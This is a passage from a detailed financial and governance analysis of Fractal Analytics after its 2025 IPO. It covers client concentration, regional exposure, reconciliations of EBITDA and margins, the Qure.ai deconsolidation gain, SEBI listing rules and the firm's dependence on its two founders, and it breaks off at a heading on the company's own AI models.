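Zerodha's *Fractal Analytics files for ₹4,900 Crore IPO* (2025) lists Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla as Fractal's clients but gives no source. These are exactly the "Magnificent Seven", a stock-market nickname for seven very large American technology companies. Paul's *AI Firm Fractal Analytics’ ₹49 Billion IPO* (2025) names four of the same companies.

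Velamakanni confirmed part of this in March 2026, when he told analysts that Fractal had become a preferred supplier to two Magnificent Seven clients, without naming them. The press may be right that more of the seven are clients, but the individual names are unconfirmed. Fractal also won Microsoft's 2025 Partner of the Year award in retail and consumer goods, but that award is for work partners do with Microsoft's technology and does not show that Microsoft buys anything from Fractal.

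Revenue from technology, media and telecoms clients shrank by 1% in FY26, by 19% in the last quarter of that year and by 22% in the quarter to June 2026. In March, Bhat traced the decline to a telecoms client in Australia and a technology client in the United States. By June, revenue from one client in the sector had fallen below $20 million a year. Velamakanni said the company would have grown 37% in the June quarter without this sector, instead of 20%.

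Asked for the cause in July, Velamakanni mostly blamed Fractal's own execution. He also said that big technology companies had almost doubled their capital spending on AI and were under pressure to cut running costs, which include what they pay Fractal. If so, the AI boom has reduced Fractal's revenue from some of the companies driving it. He expected the sector to grow again from the following quarter. Business Standard reports that healthcare and banking led growth in the September quarter.

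### How far long relationships protect Fractal

The broker ICICI Direct lists the top ten clients' share of revenue among the main risks, along with the possibility that clients will take AI work in-house. JM Financial Services, another broker, also treats concentration as a weakness, but argues that multi-year engagements with large clients make revenue steadier and clients less likely to leave.

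There is good evidence that Fractal's clients stay. Fractal had served its top ten clients of FY25 for more than eight years on average, and it reported no loss of revenue from departing clients in the June 2026 quarter. Its net promoter score, the percentage of clients who would strongly recommend it minus the percentage who would not, was 77. Existing clients produced 17 of the 19 percentage points of growth in FY26.

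But clients can stay and still spend less. Revenue from technology, media and telecoms fell 22% in the same quarter that Fractal reported no client departures and 117% retention. Banking and insurance revenue fell 18% in FY24, though it passed its old level a year later. An eight-year relationship is usually a series of separate projects, each with its own statement of work, and the client can order fewer of them.

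AI may make such cuts more common. Velamakanni told analysts in July that paid work on dashboards and one-off analyses would soon disappear, and that some jobs that used to take a year could now take a month. He expects clients to order so many more projects that total revenue still rises. Until they do, Fractal has to find new work from each client just to keep its revenue from falling.

Long relationships may also count for less in winning the biggest contracts. Fractal used to earn most of its revenue by dealing directly with clients, but five of its largest deals in the June 2026 quarter came through a partner. Its partners include the data company Databricks and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Velamakanni said that who is considered for the biggest deals now depends on partnerships.

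The top ten clients' share of revenue fell from 55.9% to 51.8% in the year to June 2026. Velamakanni presented this as a reduction in risk, which is partly right, because healthcare and banking grew quickly. But the share also falls when a top client cuts its spending, which is the main risk of depending on a few large clients.

Fractal's spread across industries seems to protect it better than the age of its client relationships. Its revenue grew 9% at constant exchange rates in the June quarter, even though revenue from technology clients fell sharply. It may have survived a worse setback when it was much smaller. A Junior VC describes Fractal losing General Motors as a client, though a blog is weaker evidence than a filing. The more realistic danger today is that two or three of the top five clients cut their budgets in the same year.

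### The United States and India

Such cuts could have a common cause in the United States, where one government's decisions can affect clients in different industries. The country supplied 66.0% of Fractal's revenue in FY23, 61.9% in FY24, 65.2% in FY25 and 64.9% in the half-year to September 2025. Fractal assigns revenue to the place where it bills the client, so some of this work may serve operations elsewhere, but the money comes from American budgets. Early in FY26, tariffs made packaged goods companies and retailers more cautious, and growth slowed in Fractal's largest industry.

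Europe, the second-largest market, grew from 17.5% of revenue in FY25 to 21.0% in the following half-year. Dependence on the United States has not fallen much, because American revenue has also grown quickly. In the June 2026 quarter, revenue rose 24% in the Americas and 25% in Europe, but fell 2% in Asia-Pacific and other markets, partly because of the conflict in the Middle East.

In August 2026 Fractal opened a business unit for India. Its third test for a Must Win Client, 30 million customers, is most useful there because an Indian bank or telecoms company can reach that number long before it has $10 billion in revenue. The public sector is another possible market. In July, Mumbai's municipal corporation agreed to try Cogentiq Health in several public hospitals and will decide after the pilot whether to extend it across the city.

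However, Fractal's business in India is still small. Revenue there grew 22% in FY25, to ₹232 crore, but only 3% in the half-year to September 2025. Even if Indian revenue had been twice as high in FY25, with no change elsewhere, the United States would still have supplied 60% of Fractal's total.

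## Profit margins and why they swing

Fractal earns most of its revenue in dollars but pays many of its staff in rupees, so its profits depend partly on the exchange rate. The biggest swings in its reported margins had other causes, and some of those swings disappear when profit is measured differently. A margin is profit as a percentage of revenue, and the documents about Fractal include at least four kinds of profit.

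Net profit is what remains after all costs and tax. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Depreciation and amortisation spread the cost of things such as laptops and purchased software over the years the company uses them. Adjusted EBITDA also leaves out share-option costs, certain bonuses, other income, exceptional items and associates' results.

*Capturing AI Revolution with Enterprise Solutions* (2026), an ICICI Securities research note under the ICICI Direct brand, includes a third version of EBITDA, labelled operating EBITDA in its table. It is revenue minus staff pay, share options and other running costs. Unlike plain EBITDA, it excludes interest on Fractal's savings, exceptional items and the company's share of Qure.ai's losses. Unlike adjusted EBITDA, it counts share options and all bonuses as costs.

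| % of revenue | FY23 | FY24 | FY25 | Half-year to September 2024 | Half-year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | 22.0 | 4.4 | 14.4 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Operating EBITDA | −5.9 | 3.3 | 12.7 | 10.3 | 12.8 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | 6.8 | 10.6 | 17.4 | 15.9 | 15.0 |
| Net profit | 9.8 | −2.5 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 4.5 |

The two half-year figures for operating EBITDA apply ICICI's method to numbers that Fractal Analytics gives in the red herring prospectus.

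EBITDA and net profit fell sharply in FY24 and recovered in FY25, while operating and adjusted EBITDA rose in both years. Depending on the measure, the FY24 margin either fell by more than 17 percentage points or rose by nine.

Between the two half-years, adjusted EBITDA fell from 15.9% to 15.0% of revenue, while operating EBITDA rose from 10.3% to 12.8%. Share options and related bonuses cost ₹73 crore in the earlier half-year and ₹34 crore in the later one. This decrease raised only operating EBITDA, because adjusted EBITDA excludes these costs.

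### How a loss in FY23 became a profit

FY23 causes most of the confusion. Fractal lost money on its business that year and still reported a profit.

| FY23 | ₹ crore |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,985.4 |
| Other income | 58.3 |
| Expenses | −2,225.2 |
| Share of Qure.ai's loss | −29.0 |
| **Loss before exceptional items and tax** | **−210.5** |
| Exceptional items | 523.9 |
| **Profit before tax** | **313.4** |
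| Tax | −119.0 |
| **Profit for the year** | **194.4** |

The exceptional items came mostly from Fractal's loss of control of Qure.ai. While Fractal controlled Qure.ai, its accounts included Qure.ai's assets and debts at their book values, which were small. When a parent company loses control of a subsidiary but keeps its shares, accounting rules treat this much like a sale. The parent removes the subsidiary's assets and debts from its accounts and records its remaining shares at their current value. If the subsidiary's net book value was ₹10 crore and the shares are worth ₹100 crore, the parent records a gain of ₹90 crore, although it receives no cash.

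Fractal recorded a gain of ₹541.0 crore in this way, according to the draft prospectus chapter published on India Infoline. It also wrote off ₹17.1 crore of intangible assets, leaving a net gain of ₹523.9 crore. The change reduced the cash in Fractal's accounts by ₹15.9 crore because they no longer included Qure.ai's bank balance.

The gain also raised the tax charge, because Fractal set aside ₹101.6 crore for the tax it might owe if it sold the Qure.ai shares. Without the exceptional items and this provision, it would have lost about ₹228 crore in FY23, or 11% of revenue. The gain did not come from what clients paid Fractal that year, though Qure.ai may well have been worth the value Fractal recorded.

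Qure.ai affected later profits too. Fractal revalued its stake in the company down by ₹5.5 crore in FY24 and up by ₹27.0 crore in FY25. After India cut its tax on long-term capital gains from 20% to 12.5%, Fractal cancelled ₹37.0 crore of the tax it had provided for. Most of that probably related to Qure.ai, since the same cut would reduce a provision of ₹101.6 crore by about ₹38 crore.

As a result, Fractal's tax charge in FY25 was only 7.3% of its profit before tax. Without the revaluation and the cancelled tax, its net profit would have been about ₹161 crore instead of ₹221 crore, and its net margin 5.8% instead of 8.0%. FY25 was still a large improvement on the two years before it.

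### From EBITDA to adjusted EBITDA

The next table reconciles net profit to each version of EBITDA. It shows FY23 and FY25 side by side because the adjustments had opposite effects in the two years.

| ₹ crore | FY23 | FY25 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit for the year | 194.4 | 220.6 |
| Add tax | 119.0 | 17.4 |
| Add depreciation and amortisation | 78.1 | 102.3 |
| Add finance costs, mainly interest | 45.3 | 57.7 |
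| **EBITDA** | **436.8** | **398.0** |
| Remove other income | −58.3 | −50.8 |
| Remove exceptional gains | −523.9 | −27.0 |
| Add back share of Qure.ai's loss | 29.0 | 29.7 |
| **Operating EBITDA** | **−116.4** | **349.9** |
| Add back share-option costs | 158.7 | 79.8 |
| Add back cash bonuses tied to options | 37.9 | 23.1 |
| Add back retention bonuses from acquisitions | 54.1 | 29.3 |
| **Adjusted EBITDA** | **134.3** | **482.1** |

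Removing the exceptional gain is clearly right for judging how the business is doing. It makes FY23 look much worse, so Fractal's adjustments don't all improve its results. The last three additions are harder to defend. They all concern what Fractal gives its staff, and they turned an operating loss of ₹116 crore in FY23 into a profit of ₹134 crore.

A share option lets an employee buy a share later at a price set in advance. Fractal estimates what its options are worth when it grants them and records that value as an expense over the one to four years before employees can use them. Most of the expense falls early. Suppose a company grants options worth ₹48 crore, and employees can use a quarter of them after each of the next four years. The company spreads the ₹12 crore value of each batch over that batch's wait of one, two, three or four years. The total expense is ₹25 crore in the first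 year (12 + 6 + 4 + 3), ₹13 crore in the second, ₹7 crore in the third and ₹3 crore in the fourth.

Fractal's share-option expense fell from 8.0% of revenue in FY23 to 4.4% in FY24 and 2.9% in FY25 because the company had made a large grant near the end of FY22. The best argument for leaving this expense out of the profit margin is that it uses no cash and depends heavily on the date of the last big grant. Including it would mislead an investor comparing how well Fractal ran its projects in FY23 and FY25.

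Options are part of employees' pay, and without them Fractal would presumably have to offer higher salaries. Shareholders bear the cost because each new share reduces their part of the profit. Fractal's earnings per share in FY25 were ₹14.49 on existing shares, but ₹13.36, or 8% less, when including the shares that options and similar rights could create.

The case for excluding the bonuses is weaker still, because Fractal pays them in cash. In all three years it paid retention bonuses to staff of companies it had bought, and it is now in talks to buy more start-ups, so these costs are likely to return. Operating EBITDA is therefore the better guide to what the business earns for its shareholders.

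The choice matters less than it did, because options and these bonuses came to 1.2% of revenue in the quarter to June 2026. But they can rise again quickly, as they did in 2025, from ₹11 crore in the June quarter to about ₹23 crore in the September quarter.

### What improved the operating margin

Fractal's operating EBITDA rose from −5.9% of revenue in FY23 to 12.7% in FY25. Operating EBITDA is revenue minus three kinds of cost, so the sources of the gain are easy to separate.

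| Percentage points of revenue saved | FY23 to FY24 | FY24 to FY25 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pay and benefits | 1.9 | 6.6 | 8.5 |
| Share options | 3.6 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Other expenses | 3.7 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| **Gain in operating EBITDA margin** | **9.2** | **9.3** | **18.5** |

The margin rose by almost the same amount in each year, but for different reasons. In FY24, most of the gain came from lower overheads and the falling cost of old share options. Fractal did not earn much more from each rupee it spent on pay until FY25, and that kind of improvement is more likely to last.

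Many of the savings in other expenses were one-off. In FY23 Fractal lost ₹15.2 crore on currency contracts and paid extra legal fees for acquisitions. It also deposited some tax late and made a provision for the offence, without admitting guilt. Recruitment cost ₹16.9 crore that year, mostly through outside agencies. In FY24 Fractal did more of its own recruiting and spent ₹3.3 crore.

Fractal's margin can rise or fall with the share of staff time that clients pay for, because an analyst between projects costs as much as one working on a project. If Fractal had lost 1% of its revenue in FY25 and kept the same staff, its operating EBITDA would have fallen by ₹28 crore, or 8%. Fractal attributes part of its margin improvement to fuller use of staff time, but the draft prospectus's discussion of results gives no utilization rate to show how much this helped.

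Fractal Analytics told analysts in July 2026 that extra staff, hired "to support future growth", had reduced its gross margin by 1.69 percentage points in the June quarter. That is about ₹15 crore. Some of these people may already have been working for clients, so idle time may not account for the whole amount.

Another sign is revenue per billable employee, or person whose work Fractal can charge for. It was about $85,000 in the December 2025 results, according to Quartr's *Fractal Analytics (FRACTAL) Q3 25/26 earnings summary*. Fractal's *Performance Update* (2026) puts it at $83,000 for the twelve months to June 2026, down in dollars but up slightly in rupees. Fractal seems to have been hiring a little faster than it could find paid work.

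Staff departures also cost money because Fractal has to recruit and train replacements. The draft prospectus's discussion of results gives no attrition rate, but one visible part of the expense, retention bonuses for staff of acquired companies, fell from 2.7% of revenue in FY23 to 1.1% in FY25. This is weak evidence that fewer people were leaving, since the bonuses agreed in earlier acquisitions may just have been running out.

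### Spending on new businesses

The Fractal Alpha segment's losses equalled 3.1% of company revenue in FY23 and 1.0% in FY25. This decline accounts for about two points of the 18.5-point gain, spread across the three kinds of cost in the table. In February 2026, the brokerage PL (2026) called the segment a historical drag on profit and assumed that it would break even in FY27. That now looks doubtful, because the segment's loss in the June 2026 quarter was 1.5% of company revenue and much of the planned spending on it is still to come.

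Research spending lowers Fractal's EBITDA margin by less than its size suggests. Fractal spent ₹61 crore on research and development in the June quarter, or 6.7% of revenue, but recorded only ₹41 crore of it as an expense. It put the other ₹20 crore on the balance sheet as an asset because it expects the software to bring in money later. Fractal will expense that amount over several years as amortisation, which every version of EBITDA excludes. So if Fractal builds more of its own products, part of their cost will never appear in EBITDA.

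Fractal's share of Qure.ai's losses reduces net profit and plain EBITDA but not the operating or adjusted measures. That share rose from ₹29.7 crore in FY25 to about ₹70 crore in FY26. The FY26 figure is the difference between profit without associates (₹357.1 crore) and with them (₹286.8 crore) in Multibagg's *Fractal FY26 Results*. The growing loss helps explain why net margin fell in the half-year to September 2025 while operating EBITDA rose.

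### How a weaker rupee raises the margin

Suppose Fractal charges an American client $100,000 for a project. It spends $50,000 on staff in the United States and ₹2.55 million on staff in India.

| | ₹85 to the dollar | ₹93.5 to the dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue (₹ million) | 8.50 | 9.35 |
| American costs (₹ million) | 4.25 | 4.68 |
| Indian costs (₹ million) | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| Profit (₹ million) | 1.70 | 2.13 |
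| **Margin** | **20.0%** | **22.7%** |

The weaker rupee raises the margin by 2.7 percentage points because Indian salaries stay fixed in rupees, even though the client pays the same price and the staff do the same work. If the rupee strengthened, the margin would fall in the same way. Fractal uses currency contracts to fix the exchange rate on part of its future revenue, which delays the effect but doesn't remove it.

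The actual effect in the June 2026 quarter was about as large as in this example. Gross margin rose by 0.29 points over the year, to 45.7%. Bhat said the weaker rupee had added 2.73 points, while annual pay rises had reduced it by 0.75 points and additional staff by 1.69. At an unchanged exchange rate, gross margin would have fallen to about 43%.

Exchange rates also affect growth, so Fractal reports a second growth rate that estimates how much revenue would have grown if exchange rates had stayed where they were a year earlier. In the June quarter, revenue grew 20% in rupees and 9% at constant exchange rates.

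### The profit test for a listing

Because of its early losses, Fractal did not meet the profit test in Regulation 6(1)(b) of SEBI's rules on share issues when it went public, as it disclosed in its abridged prospectus. The test requires an operating profit in each of the three preceding years, averaging at least ₹15 crore a year.

The reported profit for FY23 didn't help Fractal pass the profit tests, because the Qure.ai gain was not operating profit. Operating EBITDA minus depreciation and amortisation was a loss of ₹194.5 crore in FY23, a loss of ₹9.8 crore in FY24 and a profit of ₹247.6 crore in FY25. By this measure, Fractal failed the yearly test in FY23 and FY24, and its three-year average of about ₹14 crore was slightly below the required level.

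The alternative route, under Regulation 6(2), shifts most of the shares to institutions such as mutual funds, insurers and banks.

| Part of the offer, excluding shares reserved for employees | Ordinary route | Fractal's route |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | at most 50% | at least 75% |
| Larger non-institutional bidders | at least 15% | at most 15% |
| Small investors | at least 35% | at most 10% |

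If institutions don't take up their 75%, the company has to cancel the sale and refund everyone. The rule is based on the idea that professional investors can better judge a company that lacks a steady record of profit, and that their willingness to buy is a check on it. For Fractal, it meant that small investors could buy at most about ₹280 crore of shares, compared with at least ₹990 crore under the ordinary route.

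The restriction was based on Fractal's past, and its operating results were much better by the time of the sale. Still, it gave some protection to small investors, who could easily have mistaken the reported FY23 profit for a sign that the business had been profitable before.

### Results since the listing

Fractal has published four sets of quarterly results since its shares began trading. The table adds the two quarters before them for comparison.

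| Quarter to | Revenue (₹ crore) | Net profit (₹ crore) | Net margin | Operating cash flow (₹ crore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 760.5 | 37.7 | 5.0% | −128.7 |
| September 2025 | 798.5 | 33.2 | 4.2% | 107.3 |
| December 2025 | 854.4 | 100.1 | 11.7% | 129.4 |
| March 2026 | 886.3 | 115.8 | 13.1% | about 300 |
| June 2026 | 912.5 | 72.3 | 7.9% | −103.0 |
| September 2026 | 956.5 | 79.2 | 8.3% | 79.3 |

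The March cash figure is an estimate based on Fractal's statement that operating cash flow was 70% of adjusted EBITDA in the twelve months to June 2026.

Fractal's margin still swings within each year, and the pattern seems to be seasonal. Net profit tripled between the September and December 2025 quarters and fell by more than a third between the March and June 2026 quarters. Adjusted EBITDA was 15.0% of revenue in both the June and September 2025 quarters. It rose to 17.8% in December, according to Fractal (2026), and to 22% in March, then dropped to 16.8% in June. The year before, it had also risen from about 16% in the first half to about 20% in the March quarter.

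Margins drop each June, probably in part because the cost of pay rises and new staff comes before the extra revenue. Quarterly results are therefore best compared with the same quarter a year earlier, and the half-year to September 2025 is not directly comparable with full years.

The margin has been much steadier over full years. For FY26, Fractal (2026) reported that net profit rose 30% to ₹286.8 crore while revenue grew 19%.

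| % of revenue | FY25 | FY26 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 46.1 | 47.0 |
| EBITDA | 14.4 | 14.8 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | 17.4 | 17.6 |
| Net profit | 8.0 | 8.7 |

None of these moved by as much as one percentage point, whereas the EBITDA margin had moved by ten points the year before. The underlying gain in net margin may be larger than the reported one, since one-off items raised the FY25 figure by about two points.

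In the quarter to September 2026, revenue grew 19.8% in rupees but 10.3% at constant exchange rates, so almost half of the reported growth came from exchange-rate changes. Business Standard reports that revenue rose 79% from healthcare clients and 30% from banking and insurance clients. Revenue from technology, media and telecoms clients grew 6% from the previous quarter, as Velamakanni had predicted in July.

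Net profit rose 139% from a year earlier, to ₹79.2 crore, but the year-earlier quarter was the weakest in the table. Fractal Analytics reported 71% EBITDA growth in the headline of its results release. If that figure refers to unadjusted EBITDA, then EBITDA rose from about ₹90 crore to about ₹155 crore, or from 11% of revenue to 16%.

Some of the increase in net profit comes from the share sale. At the end of June, Fractal still had ₹689 crore of the money it had raised. At an interest rate of 6.5%, that would earn about ₹11 crore a quarter. Repaying its long-term debt also saved interest, which had cost Fractal about ₹6 crore a quarter in FY25. After tax, the interest earned and saved could together account for more than 25% of the ₹46 crore rise in net profit. The interest income will shrink as Fractal spends the money.

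### Cash and currency behind the steadier margin

Cash flow is a useful check on reported profit because an accounting gain doesn't increase it. In FY23, Fractal reported a profit of ₹194 crore, but its operations used ₹31 crore of cash. They then generated ₹160 crore in FY24 and ₹397 crore in FY25, which confirms that the recovery was real.

Cash flow is more seasonal than profit. Fractal pays staff the previous year's variable pay in the June quarter, so cash flow is regularly negative then. It recovers later, so a negative June quarter isn't by itself a reason for concern.

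Net profit for the half-year to September more than doubled, from ₹70.9 crore in 2025 to ₹151.5 crore in 2026. But operations used ₹23.7 crore of cash, according to Makhana Mornings, slightly more than the ₹21.4 crore they had used a year earlier. Operating cash flow improved year on year in the June quarter but fell by about 25% in the September quarter. Slower payment by clients or higher taxes could explain the fall. Over the twelve months to September 2026, operations produced roughly ₹400 crore of cash, about the same as in FY25, although profit was much higher.

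The weaker rupee is also a large part of the reason the margin has been steadier. Adjusted EBITDA rose from 15.0% to 16.8% of revenue in the year to the June 2026 quarter. The currency change added 2.7 points to gross margin alone, so at an unchanged exchange rate the adjusted margin would probably have fallen to about 14%. In the September quarter gross margin fell despite a weaker rupee, and Fractal attributed the decline partly to hiring AI engineers.

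Brokers expect the margin to keep rising. PL forecast in February that operating EBITDA would reach 16.1% of revenue in FY27 and 17.0% in FY28. In a later note, PL (2026) argued that the move towards outcome-based pricing would help. ICICI Securities also expects higher margins as more clients use the same software, but warns that investment in platforms and skilled staff could keep margins volatile in the near term.

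The FY27 forecast is achievable because operating EBITDA was already about 15.6% of revenue in the June quarter, and the second half of the year is usually stronger. The large swings of FY23 to FY25 are unlikely to return in the same form, since they came mostly from the Qure.ai gain and one large grant of share options.

It is too early to call the margin stable. For now, a falling rupee is covering the cost of higher pay and a larger staff. If the rupee stops falling, the new staff will have to bring in enough revenue to cover that cost.

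## Dependence on the two founders

Velamakanni and Agrawal have been at Fractal for more than 25 years. A company can come to depend on its founders in several ways. Clients may buy because they trust a founder personally, so some of them might leave when he does. A founder may also make the most important decisions, such as which companies to buy, so nobody else has much practice at making them when he leaves. Or he may control so many votes that other shareholders can't remove him, which hurts the company if he stays too long.

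Fractal seems to depend on its founders most for decisions and less for client relationships. It depends very little on their votes, though that could change as its large investors sell shares.

### The founders and their jobs

Velamakanni has a degree in electrical engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, and Agrawal has one in commerce from Bangalore University. Both hold a postgraduate diploma from the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad. Velamakanni has been a director since the company's registration in March 2000 and was its chief executive from 2006 to 2016, according to The Org's *Srikanth Velamakanni*. He is now group chief executive and executive vice-chairman, and the only executive on the board.

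Agrawal's position is less clear. The Reuters article *India's Fractal Analytics gets SEBI nod for country's first AI-focused IPO* calls him chief executive and Velamakanni group chief executive, but the company's abridged prospectus lists Agrawal as a non-executive director. This is probably because he works for a subsidiary. He lives in the United States and is a director of both the American subsidiary and Asper.ai. He probably became chief executive when Velamakanni gave up that title in 2016.

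Fractal's price-band advertisement lists the seven people who signed its founding document. Indian law required seven signatories for a public company, so some of them may not really have been founders. Only Velamakanni and Agrawal are still promoters. A Junior VC reports that two founders left during the first decade, but neither the advertisement nor the abridged prospectus explains any departures.

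Fractal has survived the loss of founders before, when it was much smaller. The founders' dispute that worried venture firms in 2006 and 2007 suggests a quarrel between the remaining two could do more damage than a planned retirement.

### Client relationships

Fractal Analytics' official profile, *Srikanth Velamakanni*, lists strengthening client partnerships and increasing revenue among Velamakanni's duties. Agrawal lives in Fractal's largest market. Both men probably know senior executives at the biggest clients, and because a few accounts bring in so much of the revenue, a few personal relationships could matter a great deal.

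Client business partners and, above them, the heads of industry or regional practices run the accounts from day to day, rather than the founders. The Org's *Fractal*, an organisation chart from before the listing, shows Sankar Narayanan in charge of banking, insurance, healthcare and technology, and Sandeep Dutta in charge of Asia-Pacific. Two founders would struggle to manage more than 50 clients that each pay over $1 million a year.

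The *IPO Report* from the broker GEPL Capital calls Fractal's client relationships "deep and sticky". But the founders have been at Fractal throughout, so long relationships can't show whether clients are loyal to the founders or to the company.

A small test came in March 2026, when Mrunali Majmudar left senior management by mutual agreement, as Fractal Analytics announced in *Changes in Senior Management of the Company* (2026). She had led the consumer goods and retail practice, which serves Fractal's largest industry, according to Whalesbook's *Fractal Analytics Appoints New CTO; Senior Management Changes Announced* (2026). In the following quarter, revenue from that industry was still 19% higher than a year earlier.

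These clients evidently didn't leave immediately after the head of their practice did. The evidence is weak, though, because existing contracts can sustain revenue for a single quarter and the weaker rupee inflated the growth rate. It also doesn't show what would happen if a founder left.

### Strategic judgement

Velamakanni's job also covers long-term strategy, acquisitions and international expansion, according to The Mainstream's *Srikanth Velamakanni takes on an expanded role*. Since the listing, he has set the target for output-based pricing, made the case for Cogentiq and described the talks with start-ups. Fractal has a chief strategy officer, Satish Raman, but investors have heard about its strategy mainly from Velamakanni.

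The founders' record with new ventures is mixed. Qure.ai has done well, but early products never became a large part of the business. A new chief executive might choose better or worse, but would have to learn quickly which of Fractal's many small ventures deserve more money.

Before the listing, Fractal Analytics' *Amended and Restated Shareholders' Agreement* (2025) required both Apax and TPG to approve acquisitions and joint ventures costing more than $20 million in a year, as well as large departures from the annual budget. These vetoes limited the harm a founder's bad idea could do, but investors who can reject a proposal may still rely on the founder for a better one.

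Fractal has also replaced several senior managers since it listed. Shashidhar Ramakrishnaiah joined senior management as chief technology officer in March 2026. In a June filing, the company announced that Leandro DalleMule, who has more than 30 years' experience, would lead its financial services and insurance practice. On 31 August, it announced Shilpa Kedia's appointment as chief financial officer. That announcement still described Velamakanni as group chief executive (Fractal Analytics, 2026).

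The new managers could eventually take over decisions that the founders now make. For the next year or two, however, the founders may matter more, because the new managers have less experience of how Fractal works.

### Control of votes

Fractal's founders do not own enough shares to control the company, though founders of Indian companies often do. The table shows each holder's percentage of the shares in issue, calculated from the price-band advertisement at the final price of ₹900.

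| | Before the offer | After the offer |
|---|---|---|
| TPG | 27.0% | 22.3% |
| Apax | 19.7% | 12.7% |
| GLM Family Trust | 16.5% | 12.5% |
| **These three together** | **63.2%** | **47.5%** |
| **Promoters and their group** | **18.2%** | **17.0%** |
| **Everyone else** | **18.6%** | **35.6%** |

Fractal gives slightly lower percentages for the three investors, 59.7% before the offer and 45.0% after it, because its total includes shares that staff could get by exercising their options.

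The promoters' percentage fell only because Fractal issued new shares. Their holding is split almost evenly between two families. Including options, Velamakanni, Chetana Kumar and two related trusts had 8.7% after the offer, and Agrawal and his relatives had 8.3%. TPG alone owned more than all five promoters combined. Promoter status is therefore a poor guide to who controls Fractal, and the shareholders' agreement protected Apax and TPG from being classed as promoters.

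Shareholders can remove a director of an Indian company by a simple majority of the votes cast. If TPG, Apax and the GLM Family Trust all voted to remove Velamakanni, he would need support from the holders of about 86% of the remaining shares outside the promoter group to keep his seat. The three investors don't have to vote together, and none of them could remove him alone.

### Who could replace the chief executive

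The board can appoint or dismiss a chief executive, so shareholders rarely need to vote on it. Fractal's abridged prospectus lists nine directors.

| Director | Background | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|
| Rohan Haldea (chairman) | Partner at Apax | Apax |
| Vivek Mohan | Investor | TPG |
| Gavin Patterson | Former president and chief revenue officer of Salesforce UK | Apax and TPG together |
| Sasha Mirchandani | Investor | The family behind the GLM Family Trust |
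| Srikanth Velamakanni | Founder | His shareholder group |
| Pranay Agrawal | Founder | His shareholder group |
| Neelam Dhawan | Technology executive | Independent |
| Karen Ann Terrell | Former chief information officer of Walmart | Independent |
| Janaki Akella | Technology executive | Independent |

If the board voted on whether to replace Velamakanni and he took no part, five of the other eight directors would make a majority. The investors' four nominees would need the support of only one independent director. If Agrawal and all three independents opposed them, the vote would be tied and Velamakanni would keep his job.

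A chairman from Apax gives the investors influence over the board's agenda but limited formal power. Before the listing, Apax and TPG took turns choosing the chairman each year, and the chairman had no casting vote. Both firms also had to agree before Fractal could appoint or remove a founder, chief executive or chief financial officer, so either could stop the other from removing Velamakanni. Such vetoes usually end when an Indian company lists, so he is probably easier to replace now than in 2025.

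The founders will probably regain influence as the other large shareholders sell. Apax and TPG are likely to keep selling. Under the agreement, they and the Mirchandani family can each nominate a director after the listing only while each owns at least 5%. If all three sold to a wide range of smaller investors, the promoters' 17% would become the largest shareholding.

That block could also stop major changes that need 75% of the votes cast, such as amending the company's articles. The promoters could defeat such a proposal alone if turnout were below 68% of the shares.

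### A strength in the offer documents, a risk in the investors' contract

In its chapter on the offer price, Fractal Analytics counts its founder-led team as a strength and says its senior leaders have been with the company for more than 12 years on average. Long service helps a firm that sells knowledge of its clients, but recent management changes will have lowered that average.

None of the leading risks that Fractal listed for investors in its price-band advertisement mentions the founders. The closest is the seventh, which concerns the difficulty of keeping skilled staff. Fractal's attrition rate includes senior managers but doesn't show them separately.

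Fractal's private investors took the danger more seriously. Their 2025 agreement required the company to insure against losing either founder, for ₹25 crore for Velamakanni and at least $4 million (about ₹34 crore) for Agrawal. The combined minimum of about ₹59 crore is roughly 40% of what an average top-ten client paid in FY25. It would cover the search for a successor and some lost profit, but not the loss of a major account. Such insurance normally pays if a founder dies or becomes disabled, but not if he resigns.

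Under the agreement, a founder who resigned without good reason could not sell most of his shares for two years. He also could not work for a competitor or hire Fractal's staff for at least that long. Some of these terms may have ended when the company listed, and Indian courts are reluctant to enforce bans on competing after someone leaves a job.

The founders' own shares are a stronger reason to stay. At the offer price, each family's holding was worth roughly ₹1,400 crore, including options. In 2025 Velamakanni paid Fractal ₹48.7 crore, the balance due on partly paid shares, according to Inc42's *Fractal Bags INR 49 Cr From Cofounder Srikanth Velamakanni*. He has good reason to prepare for a departure, because he would lose money if a badly planned one damaged the company.

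### Signs that the dependence is falling

Having two founders protects Fractal against the sudden loss of either one. If Velamakanni fell ill, Agrawal could take over at once, with just as long at the company. He is less useful as a long-term successor, since both men started at Fractal in 2000 and may want to retire at about the same time. The 2016 handover, if it did go to Agrawal, passed a title from one founder to the other, so it did not show that anyone else could lead the company.

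Indian listing rules require a board to plan for succession, but not to publish the plan, and generally give it three months to replace a chief executive. The best evidence that Fractal depends less on its founders would be a named successor from outside the two families who already runs a large part of the business. Managing the industries Narayanan used to oversee, or all of Fractal's American operations, would be a serious test for such a person.

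Fractal could also disclose how many of its accounts worth more than $20 million a year have a founder as their main contact. If a founder handed one of these accounts to another manager and the client was still spending as much two years later, investors could be fairly confident that the account did not depend on the founder.

For strategy, they could watch whether someone other than Velamakanni chooses and runs the next large acquisition. Apax and TPG have good reason to push for these changes before they sell, because a company that doesn't depend on its founders should be worth more to a buyer.

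## Fractal's own AI models and research

Fractal cited its research, along with its founders' experience, as a reason for investors to value the company. In its chapter on the offer price, it said it had developed "four Gen AI foundation models", which no product company in its comparison had reported doing.

A foundation model is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Everest Group defines it as a model trained on massive unlabelled datasets, such as text from the internet. To train a language model from scratch, a developer starts with random numbers, called parameters. The model repeatedly predicts the next word in a huge collection of text, and a program adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model most of its general knowledge and usually costs millions of dollars for a competitive model.

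Further training, or post-training, starts with a finished model. The developer shows it thousands of good answers, or lets it attempt problems and rewards it for correct results. This can cost a few hundred dollars. Companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek let anyone download the parameters of some of their models, so another firm can improve one without paying for pre-training. People sometimes call the result a foundation model too, because it keeps the original's general abilities, but most of these came from the first developer.

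### The four models

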